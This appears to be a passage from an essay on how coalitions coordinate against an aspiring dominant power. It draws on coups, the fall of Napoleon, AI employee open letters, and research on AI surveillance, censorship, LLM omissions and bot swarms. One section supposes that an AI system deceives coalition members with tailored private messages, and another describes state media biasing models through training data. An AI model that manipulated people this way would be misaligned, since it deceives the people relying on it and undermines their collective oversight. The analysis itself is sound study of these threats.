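Orbach thinks Singh gives too little weight to what soldiers believe in. In February 1936, more than a thousand Japanese soldiers occupied central Tokyo. The army's leaders were divided, and some undecided officers began to lean towards the rebels, until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down and hardly anyone would defy a ruler they considered divine. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed that the troops would not turn on him while he was alive. The conspirators kept assuring colleagues that the whole army was with them, but their supporters began to abandon them once the radio announced that Hitler had survived.

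These cases damage Singh's argument less than Orbach suggests. A German officer who privately despised Hitler still had to judge whether his men and fellow officers would follow Hitler, and he could infer from the army's ideology that they would. But the cases do show that plotters can't create whatever expectations they like, because officers compare an announcement with what they already know about one another.

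A coalition's public signal can apparently work even if it isn't true. In the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. Singh argues that Yeltsin's side won by persuading everyone, partly through misinformation, that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, and canceled an attack on parliament at the last moment.

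In Turkey, by contrast, the plotters took over a major television station and made their announcement, but the coup failed. President Erdoğan addressed the nation by phone on CNN Türk, which the plotters had failed to shut down in time, and angry crowds surrounded their tanks. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz points to this and other coups that failed although the plotters controlled the national broadcaster. She also questions Singh's reading of a 1967 attempt in Ghana, where the plotters spread enough confusion to discourage senior officers from opposing them, but loyal mid-ranking officers arrested the plotters. Singh can answer that the Turkish message was badly made and left a rival channel on the air. That is plausible, but if every failure can be blamed on a bad message, it is hard to say what evidence would count against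 the theory.

Singh's statistics can also be interpreted in other ways. Coups by senior officers succeed more often, which he attributes to their greater ability to shape what others expect. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, a review of the book, objects that senior officers may just command more firepower. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk of hanging. By the stag hunt formula, if plotters stand to gain as much from success as they would lose by failing, about half of all coups should succeed, however strong or weak the governments are. Generals may have more to lose than captains and wait for better odds, in which case their higher success rate would be weak evidence of skill at coordination. However, Capozza reports that success rates are highest for plotters with the least firepower, which also counts against Sutton's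 explanation.

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) fits a global game to data on coups from 1950 to 2021. A coup succeeded in 376 (45 percent) of the 839 country-years with an attempt. The data include no direct measure of how many people joined each attempt, so the paper treats coups with broad popular participation as large and those recorded as conspiracies as small.

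| Size of the attempt | Number | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Small (conspiracies) | 198 | 0% |
| In between | 559 | 55% |
| Large (popular coups) | 82 | 87% |

The pattern fits the idea that participation decides the result, but the first row is weak evidence for it, because a plot that the authorities uncover before anyone moves looks like a conspiracy and has no chance of success. People may also join a coup because it is already winning.

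Participants seem to know little about how strong the regime is. Baker and colleagues estimate that the noise in private signals has a standard deviation of about 1 on the usual scale of regime strength from 0 to 1. More than 60 percent of participants would then misjudge the regime's strength by at least half the length of the scale. If that is roughly right, officers have good reason to pay attention to radio broadcasts. However, the estimate depends on the researchers' assumption that conspiracies involve less than a tenth of potential participants and popular coups more than nine tenths. Baker and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments that give only limited support to the predictions of global games.

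### The states that turned on Napoleon

In October 1812, while Napoleon was in Russia, General Claude-François de Malet attempted a coup of the kind Singh describes. He escaped from an asylum in Paris, announced that Napoleon was dead and used forged papers to get troops to arrest the minister of police. The coup lasted a few hours, until officers at the Paris garrison's headquarters recognised the deception and seized him.

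The states that Napoleon had forced into alliance took longer to turn against him. Austria and Prussia had both lost wars to him, and both supplied troops for his invasion of Russia. More than 600,000 men, counting reinforcements, took part in that campaign, and perhaps half a million died, deserted or were captured. His allies then left him one after another.

| Date | Who changed sides | What had happened first |
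|---|---|---|
| December 30, 1812 | General Yorck's Prussian corps | The French army had collapsed, and Russian troops had cut Yorck off |
| February and March 1813 | Prussia | Russian armies had advanced into Prussia, and its king had left Berlin, where there was a French garrison |
| August 12, 1813 | Austria | Austria had mobilized during a summer truce, and Napoleon had not accepted its peace terms |
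| October 8, 1813 | Bavaria | The allies had beaten several of Napoleon's marshals, and Austria had promised to respect Bavaria's sovereignty |
| October 18, 1813 | Saxon troops at Leipzig | The allies greatly outnumbered Napoleon in a battle that he was losing |

Yorck was the member with the lowest threshold. He declared his corps neutral without permission. His king publicly disowned him, but two months later the king signed an alliance with Russia.

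If the coalition had lacked only shared knowledge of Napoleon's weakness, it should have formed in the winter of 1812–13. That December, his government published a bulletin admitting the disaster in Russia, so every court in Europe knew of it and knew that the others did. Yet Austria waited another eight months, and Bavaria sent Napoleon fresh troops. He raised a new army and won two battles in May. The king of Saxony, who had reached an understanding with Austria in April, returned to Napoleon after the first. That battle had hardly changed either side's resources, so the king's beliefs seem to have changed. But French troops were back in his capital within a week, and he may have had little choice.

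Napoleon's strength alone doesn't explain the timing either. Austria joined the coalition in August 1813, when he had far more soldiers in Germany than in January. By then Russia and Prussia had shown that they would go on fighting after two defeats, and Britain had agreed to subsidize them. Austria could bring well over 100,000 men, enough to turn rough equality into clear superiority. In June it had promised its future partners that it would join if Napoleon rejected its terms. Austria had reasons besides fear to delay. Metternich, its foreign minister, did not want to replace French domination with Russian, and Austria could ask for a great deal while both sides needed it.

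Napoleon's resentful allies had long known of one another's resentment, but that had not been enough to unite them against him. When Austria went to war with him in 1809, Prussia stayed out and Austria lost. The destruction of his army in Russia therefore looks necessary for the later coalition, but it wasn't sufficient. The coalition also depended on promises, subsidies and guarantees, and on what each state thought the others would do.

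Invented numbers can illustrate this in the model of regime change. If attacking costs 0.6, a regime falls only if its strength is below 0.4. Suppose the Russian campaign cut Napoleon's strength from 0.9 to 0.5, and the subsidies and guarantees reduced the cost of attacking to 0.45, which raised the threshold to 0.55. Napoleon would then fall because his strength is below the threshold, though he would have survived either change alone.

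The last to change sides had the least effect. Only a few thousand Saxons crossed the lines at Leipzig, where the allies had more than 300,000 men and Napoleon about 200,000. Their defection was much more a sign of who was winning than a cause of it. The allies still worried that one of them would drop out. In March 1814, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make a separate peace. Napoleon abdicated the following month.

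### Letters meant to create common knowledge

Some people who worry about advanced AI have deliberately publicized their shared views. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that calls for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its introduction says that such concerns can be hard to voice and that the statement is meant to create common knowledge of how many experts share them. The signatories included leading researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

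In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose stated aim is also to create common knowledge. It calls for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses humans until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people eventually signed it, but the heads of the three companies were not among the initial signatories.

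The 2023 statement probably made it easier to talk about extinction without embarrassment, the benefit Yudkowsky sees in a fire alarm. A week later, the British government announced that it would host the first global summit on AI safety, though it may have been planning one already. The statement did not call for any action by the companies, and they went on building more powerful systems. The 2025 statement did call for action, but the 2023 signatories who could have taken it did not sign. People can all agree on a danger, and all know that they agree, without knowing who will make the sacrifices needed to avoid it.

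### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026, employees at Google and OpenAI tried to influence a decision their companies were about to make. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contracts to allow any lawful use, and on February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26.

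The dispute was between a company and the defense department of an elected government over the terms of a contract, and nothing in it requires treating the Pentagon as an aspiring dominant actor. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* sets out the Pentagon officials' reasons for their position. They denied that they intended to conduct mass surveillance or rapidly deploy autonomous weapons. They objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI for national security, especially during a technological race with China, and feared that Anthropic might raise questions at a critical moment, which Anthropic denied it would do.

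The case is still useful because the employees described their problem as one of coordination. Their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urges the leaders of Google and OpenAI to stand together in refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. It accuses the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others will give in. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* quotes the next line: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." In a passage reproduced by the blogger Reece (2026), the letter says it aims to create "shared understanding and solidarity".

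Just over 200 people had signed the open letter by the evening of February 26. The number had passed 450 when Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* appeared. By February 28 it was 666, with 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 on March 10, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reported almost a thousand. The list more than tripled in about two days and then grew much more slowly. The slowdown could mean that a cascade had run out of people with low thresholds, or just that the petition had dropped out of the news.

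The organizers, who said they belonged to no AI company or political group, verified that every signatory was a current employee and let people sign without making their names public. About half did. Verification made the count trustworthy, and more people signed because they could do so anonymously, with little risk of retaliation. But an anonymous signature is of little use to a colleague deciding whether to refuse an assignment, because she learns that hundreds of people agree with her but not whether any of them work on her team. Chwe's models suggest that knowing whether teammates agree matters more when the action is risky.

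Anyone reading the letter could also see how few people had signed. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI fewer than 10,000, so the signatures on February 28 came from about 0.3 percent of Alphabet's workforce and roughly 1 percent of OpenAI's. An executive could interpret the others' silence much as plotters want generals to interpret silence in a staged meeting, even though most of Alphabet's staff have nothing to do with military AI and many people never sign such letters.

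### What the companies did

On the evening of February 26, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the company had the same red lines as Anthropic and that this was now "an issue for the whole industry". The heads of the two rival companies had stated the same limits within a day. Altman also wrote that OpenAI would see whether it could reach an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work. He wanted the contract to exclude domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons. Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

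OpenAI made its deal, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", according to Fortune. Altman said it was bad for society when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Employees at the rival companies were more united than their leaders, and some filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

Hegseth formally determined on March 3 that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal designations. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful in August. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to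 one. The majority held that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a national-security risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the ruling as a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

The letter's theory of the dispute was only half right. Not knowing where its rivals stand does weaken a company that would refuse if they did. But the Pentagon did not need every company to agree. If three companies had each been 80 percent likely to refuse, independently of one another, the chance of all three refusing would have been only 51 percent. One company's refusal also makes acceptance more profitable for the next. Axios pointed out at the time that OpenAI could end up replacing Anthropic. If a company is tempted by that prospect, learning that a rival will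 refuse gives it a reason to accept, which makes the refusals strategic substitutes.

The red lines were also hard to use as an agreed limit. The two companies described them in similar words but disagreed about which safeguards would keep a contract within them, so OpenAI could sign and maintain that it had not crossed them. A promise to reject any contract that lacked a particular clause would have been easier to check.

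It is hard to find an action by either company that the letter clearly caused. Anthropic refused on a day when the letter was still collecting its first 200 names, so it was prepared to act alone. Altman's memo came the same evening and may have been partly a response to his own staff, but it presented the limits as long-standing beliefs. The court brief is most likely to have grown out of the letter, since employees who had found one another once could do so again.

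### Pacing the Frontier

In the next large letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 28, 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, but a rule that binds all of them removes much of the temptation to free ride. Employees could therefore sign without asking their employer to fall behind.

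Company heads followed. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block dangerous training runs, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competition.

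The order of events is consistent with the employees' letter having lowered their bosses' thresholds. An executive who calls for a slowdown risks losing staff who want to move fast, and after July each executive knew that a substantial number of employees would approve. But the executives might have spoken up without the letter, because the models became much more powerful that year and they saw the results before almost anyone else. Amodei's September statement is more likely to have influenced the other executives, since they endorsed it directly.

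Even if they gave up little by offering their support, each head of a leading American AI company can now be fairly sure that the others would accept some form of slowdown, and a government that wants to impose one knows that it need not fight all of them. But none of the four has promised to slow down on a stated date if the others do, and Amodei's proposals are not law. The statements may also be easier to make because the companies expect no such law soon.

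An earlier letter had far more effect. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, and within days more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman was back within five days. Investors were pressing for the same result, so the letter wasn't the only cause. It put pressure on the board because nearly everyone signed, and the board could not run the company without them. The signers also said what they would do, and Microsoft had offered them jobs, so the threat was believable and they would lose little by carrying it out.

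The two public statements and "We Will Not Be Divided" mostly recorded views that people already held. They made those views easier to express, and perhaps easier to organize around, but there is little sign that they changed what the companies built or sold. *Pacing the Frontier* may have helped change what executives say. The OpenAI letter changed what a board did, because the signatories told the board how they would act and not only what they thought. Austria likewise told Russia and Prussia in June 1813 how it would act, and that promise was worth more to them than another assurance that Vienna disliked Napoleon.

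## How could AI stop people from learning that others share their alarm?

A king's broadcast or a list of signatures works only if people see it and know that others are seeing it too. An aspiring dominant actor can prevent this by stopping the people who would act first, by deleting what they write, or by burying it under false messages. Governments did all of this long before AI, but they needed many people to watch, delete and write. Much of the evidence on what AI adds comes from China, where researchers can read government purchase contracts and query the country's AI models.

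### Catching the first people to act

Granovetter's riot depends on one person with a threshold of 0. If the police stop her before anyone sees her break a window, the other 99 don't riot, although none of them has become less willing to join.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest in this way. They combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of local police purchases. Police bought more facial-recognition AI in the three months after unrest. The places with the most of the technology are therefore also the places with the most unrest, which makes it hard to measure whether the technology works.

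Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. When there was unrest somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain helped to predict whether a given prefecture (an administrative area below the province) would have unrest too. Weather that favored unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect by about a quarter, and the same increase in AI and cameras combined cut it by at least half. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies made no difference either, which counts against the explanation that governments keen on technology have less unrest.

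The purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so some other difference between prefectures could still explain part of the result. The study's coefficients also imply that prefectures with more AI and cameras had slightly more unrest in average weather, perhaps because the police had bought the equipment where they expected trouble. These prefectures had less unrest only when the weather clearly favored it. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

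*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a later conference paper (August 2026), also found that identifying people matters more than filming them. It used 8.2 million street-view images to locate cameras and compared the camera locations with the sites of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial-recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. The number of cameras by itself had no reliable effect on the number of protests in a city. There were fewer protests within 200 meters of the most heavily watched places, but perhaps more in the next 200 meters, so some protesters may have moved a short distance away.

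Fear of being watched may also wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, found that surveillance made Chinese citizens more compliant at first, but that the effect weakened as they got used to it and revised their estimates of the risk. If fear does wear off, a ruler gains more in the long run from using surveillance to find particular organizers than from using it to make everyone nervous.

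Local officials still have to act on what the system detects, and they may be too lazy, frightened or sympathetic to do so. The sociologist Han Zhang studied 51,611 Chinese government contracts and found that cities which digitally monitored their own neighborhood workers had fewer protests, according to *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), from Brown University's Population Studies and Training Center. These workers carry phones that track their movements and must upload live photos to prove they are on patrol, so an official who might once have ignored a meeting now has to explain why he wasn't there.

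How much this helps a ruler depends on how many people are willing to go first. Suppose any one of ten people would start a cascade if others saw them act, and the police have a 90 percent chance of stopping each one. The police will stop all ten only 35 percent of the time. To prevent a cascade nine times in ten, they would need a 99 percent chance of stopping each person. A coalition of a few companies or states may have only one member prepared to go first, in which case a 90 percent chance of stopping that member is enough. An aspiring dominant actor can't arrest a government, but if it learns early which member is about to move, it can threaten that member or offer it a concession.

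### Letting people complain but not gather

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) found that Chinese censors concentrated on posts that might bring people together to act. The researchers downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before the censors could remove them, and later checked which had disappeared. Even vitriolic criticism of the state and its leaders was no more likely to disappear than other posts, so the censors were not simply protecting the government's reputation.

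According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, censors removed about 80 percent of posts during events with the potential for collective action, whether the writer supported the government or attacked it. On other topics they removed about 10 percent. Removing supportive posts makes sense if the aim is to stop a crowd from forming rather than to protect the government's reputation, because even readers of a post that insults the protesters learn that there is a protest.

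This kind of censorship leaves people with mutual knowledge of discontent but removes the information they need to act on it. Citizens can read hundreds of complaints and conclude that many others are unhappy, but they can't find out how many would turn up, or when and where. They are in a similar position to the four people in Chwe's square, each of whom knows enough willing people but can't count on any of them.

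*Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts this account of the censors' motives with research that instead explains censorship as a defense against news that threatens the regime's legitimacy. The two explanations often predict the same censorship. After police arrested the artist Ai Weiwei in April 2011, posts about him surged and censorship rose sharply, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*. King attributes the rise to the potential for protest, but the regime's embarrassment over the arrest could also explain it.

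Language models now do some of the sorting. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked dataset of 133,000 items, with instructions for AI models to rank sensitive content and assign it to 38 categories. The dataset seems to be mainly for monitoring public opinion. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), AI tools make the first scan and human reviewers decide the ambiguous cases, partly because recognizing coded slang takes deep cultural familiarity. Chinese exports of censorship systems are spreading the same technology abroad.

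None of this measures how many more posts censors catch with AI, or whether that reduces protest. The most likely gain is speed. Suppose 100 people have read a call to gather, and the number of readers doubles every half hour. If a censor takes four hours to find it, 25,600 people will have read it, and many will guess that thousands of others have too. A censor who finds it in ten minutes leaves about 126 readers, each with little reason to think that anyone else saw it.

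### Fake crowds

People who can't count the opposition directly may judge its size by what they see online. Suppose a person in Kuran's model will side openly with the opposition only if its share of support seems to exceed 35 percent. She follows 1,000 real people, and 400 of them openly oppose the ruler, so she joins them. If the ruler adds 150 convincing fake supporters to her feed, the opposition's visible share falls to 34.8 percent and she keeps quiet. Her silence then lowers the real share for the next person. She could correct for the fakes if she knew how many there were, but, as in Edmond's theory of propaganda, the ruler has no reason to tell her.

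AI could also create a fake crowd of opposition supporters. The Hong Kong students were less likely to march when they expected more people to join, so inflated reports of support might persuade people that a routine protest doesn't need them.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that swarms of AI agents could produce "synthetic consensus". Each agent would keep a stable identity and memory, write in its own style, adjust to people's replies and coordinate with the others across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts could be detected because they posted the same text at the same time. A swarm could spread its message through communities that normally disagree, so it would look as if independent people from all sides were reaching the same view.

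Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and the best-known earlier case is a reason for caution about expecting them. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter in 2016, but 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. It relied on human workers, who are more expensive and slower to adapt than AI agents. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms (2026)*, which examines Mali and Ethiopia, still described swarms as a "plausible near-future escalation" and a mixture of AI and human effort as the likelier threat for now.

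*Puppets or partners* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes campaigns in which real people already post messages that an AI system has written for them in their own style. Investigative reporters found that a tool of this kind, LogiVote, had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a system that builds psychological profiles of political targets and generates propaganda at scale. They also document campaigns against Hong Kong's protest movement in 2020 and around Taiwan's election in 2024.

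Readers who treat such posts as independent opinions are mistaken, even though a real person stands behind each account. A hundred posts might reflect one organizer's decision and a hundred people's willingness to tap a button, which is weak evidence of how many would take a risk. These cases show that people build, sell and use the tools, but not that the tools have changed how many people protest.

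### Assistants that leave things out

An AI assistant can affect whether people find out that there is anything to be alarmed about in the first place, and whether they learn that others have resisted before.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored elsewhere. It refused, with an error message or a blank, on only 12 (1.9 percent). On another 72, about 11 percent, its written reasoning mentioned the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Most of these cases involved criticism of the government or its leaders and calls for collective action. None of the 20 harmless comparison topics produced either result. Counting keywords is a crude test because it can flag answers that discuss the topic in other words and miss answers that name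 the topic but leave out what matters.

Other tests found far more refusals. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36 percent of the time and BaiChuan, another Chinese model, 60 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 3 percent of the time. DeepSeek's rate is much higher than the one Qiu and colleagues found, partly because Pan and Xu also counted stock replies in which a model said it couldn't answer. Some answers were false, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

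Pan and Xu think that government regulation is an important cause, because the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on less sensitive topics. Since August 2023, China has required security assessments for AI services with the "capacity for social mobilization". ChatGLM, the one Chinese model in the study that predated the rules, refused only 10 percent of the time. A single early model is thin evidence, and Pan and Xu caution that their study can't establish that the rules caused the refusals. But companies have to prepare for inspection. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite reports that the regulator expects each company to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that its model must decline to answer. About half of the questions to be declined concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party, so this censorship covers more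 than calls to gather.

Russian and Western models leave things out too. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from China, Russia and Western countries about political figures in six languages. They found refusals or omissions in models from all three groups, mostly tailored to the audience in the provider's own country. A user may therefore learn more from a foreign assistant, unless the government blocks it, as China did with ChatGPT in 2023. Omissions can also pass from one model to another. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that DeepSeek's censorship persists across languages and in smaller models trained on its answers.

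A state can influence even assistants it doesn't regulate. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found text matching Chinese state-coordinated news in 3.1 million documents of a widely used training dataset. These made up 1.64 percent of its Chinese-language portion, and between 3 and 24 percent of the documents that mentioned various political leaders and institutions. They then gave the American model Llama 2 extra training on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 articles, its answers were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Across 37 countries, commercial models also described governments more favorably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is only a correlation, but the Llama experiment shows how state media could cause it.

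These audits measured what models write and did not test whether users became less willing to resist. Even an honest assistant is limited in how well it can show people that others share their alarm, because it answers each person separately. A million people could ask whether a company was becoming too powerful and receive the same accurate warning without learning that anyone else had asked.

### A different message for each person

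In *Black Boy*, a foreman sets two men against each other by lying to each of them separately. An AI system could do something similar to a coalition. It might assure one government that its neighbors had already accepted the aspiring dominant actor's terms, offer another a private exemption, and tell a third that the danger lay elsewhere. Each government would be reacting to a private message, whereas a public statement would give them all the same facts to discuss.

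Schroeder and colleagues project "segmented realities", in which AI agents adapt misleading information to each community's language, culture and emotions, making agreement between communities harder. They cite laboratory evidence that language models can change people's deeply held beliefs, but this evidence is about persuading individuals and doesn't show what happens to a group when each member knows that the others may have seen something different.

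A simple calculation suggests that random differences in who sees a warning would do limited harm. Suppose ten members each have an independent 80 percent chance of seeing it, and everyone knows this. If seven must act for the coalition to succeed, a member who has seen the warning can be 91 percent confident that at least six others have too, which is enough to act on unless failure would be disastrous. If all ten must act, she can be only 13 percent confident that the other nine have seen it.

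An actor that can choose who misses the warning needs to change much less. In the six-member coalition from the threshold model, keeping the warning from B alone could stop the cascade at A. Personal messages are also a good way to find B, because a system that talks to every member can learn from their replies who is hesitating.

Members of a coalition can protect themselves as those two men did, by comparing what the actor has told them. If it has made incompatible promises, it is then worse off than if it had said nothing, because the members learn that it is deceiving them and each knows that the others have learned it too.

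### What could a company do without a state?

Arresting organizers requires state power, but many of the other methods do not. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant (2026)* points out that widely available language models can already classify texts and analyze social networks, which are both components of state surveillance systems. An employer could use these models to find out which of its engineers were discussing a joint refusal.

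| Method | What a company could do alone | What usually takes a state |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Monitor its own staff and users | Link street cameras to identity records and arrest people |
| Censorship | Remove posts from its own platform | Make every platform remove them |
| Fake crowds | Run them or hire a contractor | Shield the operators from prosecution |
| Biased assistants | Change its own model | Make all models comply and block foreign ones |
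| Tailored messages | Vary what it tells each user or partner | Stop people from comparing them |

Ball and Hackemann note that model providers have the most direct control over what their assistants say. Removing facts from the training data is expensive, but changing the hidden instructions that an assistant receives before each conversation is easy. In their example, Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's model, and Grok's tone changed soon afterward. Waight and colleagues mention that the company, xAI, has also acknowledged a software change that steered Grok toward a particular political topic.

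A company is less able than a state to hide shared alarm because its users and employees can usually go elsewhere. An engineer who fears that her employer reads her messages can talk to colleagues on another service, and a suspicious user can ask a rival's assistant. This protection shrinks if one company's models become much better than the rest, or if its rivals build their products on those models.

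### How suppression can fail

A ruler who silences people also loses information about them. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models citizens who differ in how much they want to dissent and how willing they are to accept punishment for it. Under perfect surveillance, those who are bold enough dissent as much as they want, and everyone else conforms completely, however unhappy they are. If 5 percent of people are that bold, the ruler will see at most 5 percent dissenting, whether a tenth or nine tenths of the others share their views. He can see who is bold, but he can't tell from people's behavior how many would turn against him if it became safe.

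This gives a ruler a reason to tolerate some bad news. Beraja and colleagues cite research that Chinese authorities have generally not censored reports of local unrest, and an argument by the political scientist Peter Lorentzen that such reports help the central government discover what local officials are hiding. Digital monitoring of officials, like that in Zhang's study, can partly replace these reports. It can show whether a worker visited a neighborhood, but people there may still tell him only what is safe. AI trained on censored material has the same weakness. Pan and Xu note that content about collective action is largely missing from the Chinese text available for training, so a model trained on that text would learn little about how protests start.

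Visible censorship can be a public signal. Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* traces China's 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns to a man who hung a banner on a bridge. Many later protesters held up blank sheets of paper. The sheets contained nothing to censor, but people understood them because they all knew what the authorities would not let protesters write. Blocking can also prompt people to look for what they have lost. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts argued in a 2018 article, cited by Qiu and colleagues, that sudden censorship can increase access to information.

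A ruler can reduce this risk by suppressing information quietly. A user who gets a fluent answer with the important part left out may notice nothing, whereas one who gets an error message knows that something is missing and may suspect that others get the same message. Quiet suppression is safer for the ruler only until somebody publishes an audit of the omissions, because all the users then learn of them at once.

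Fake crowds can also lose their value if people know they are common. Suppose citizens think their ruler is equally likely to be popular or unpopular. If a popular ruler would receive a flood of admiring posts 90 percent of the time, and an unpopular one could fake it 30 percent of the time, seeing the flood should make them 75 percent sure that he is popular. Once AI lets an unpopular ruler fake it 90 percent of the time as well, seeing the flood should not change their estimate.

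People who have learned to distrust signs of support for the ruler will also distrust signs of dissent. Schroeder and colleagues warn that real users may be dismissed as bots, and that some manipulators may even welcome exposure because of the confusion it causes. The resulting doubt helps the ruler, who only needs people to stay at home. Someone who needs evidence that others will act will stay at home if she can't believe any of it.

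Doubt about anonymous crowds does less damage to a coalition of known companies and states, because they can speak through channels the others recognize. Schroeder and colleagues expect people to rely more on verified accounts, established media and private groups. Private groups, like Chwe's cliques, help people find out what others intend but spread news slowly. Verifying signatures, as the organizers of "We Will Not Be Divided" did, also helps.

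Finally, a consensus that rests on falsified preferences can collapse quickly. After the scandal in Kuran's model, every citizen had a threshold of one quarter, but nobody spoke. Arrests, deletions and fake supporters could keep them silent for years. If these measures failed for a single day, and 26 percent of people showed their opposition, everyone else would follow. Some sincere supporters might abandon the ruler too, as the Russian survey experiments on Putin's popularity suggest. If people had been free to speak, the ruler would have seen his support decline and might have had time to respond.

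The chance of a sudden collapse offers a coalition only some reassurance, because the collapse may come after the ruler has used AI to replace the people he depended on.

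## Could AI-assisted analysis make the threat recognised earlier?

A short delay can keep a coalition from acting in time. In the earlier example of a leader who gained 0.01 of a country's power each month, opponents could still stop him if they noticed after six months, but not after eight. AI might help them notice sooner, because it can read far more data than a human staff. But someone must also judge whether the rise is dangerous, and then make that judgment public so that members know the others have seen it.

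### Detecting a rise

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published figures for its models' pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before it is trained to be an assistant. Loss falls as the model gives higher probability to the words that actually come next. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the figures for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI had tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

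A coalition would want to know what caused the jump. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of research progress at once. If so, the jump came from a backlog and may not be repeated. If AI is instead speeding up the research, the company could pull further ahead. The commenter doesn't claim to have proved the first explanation, but thinks METR should have included it.

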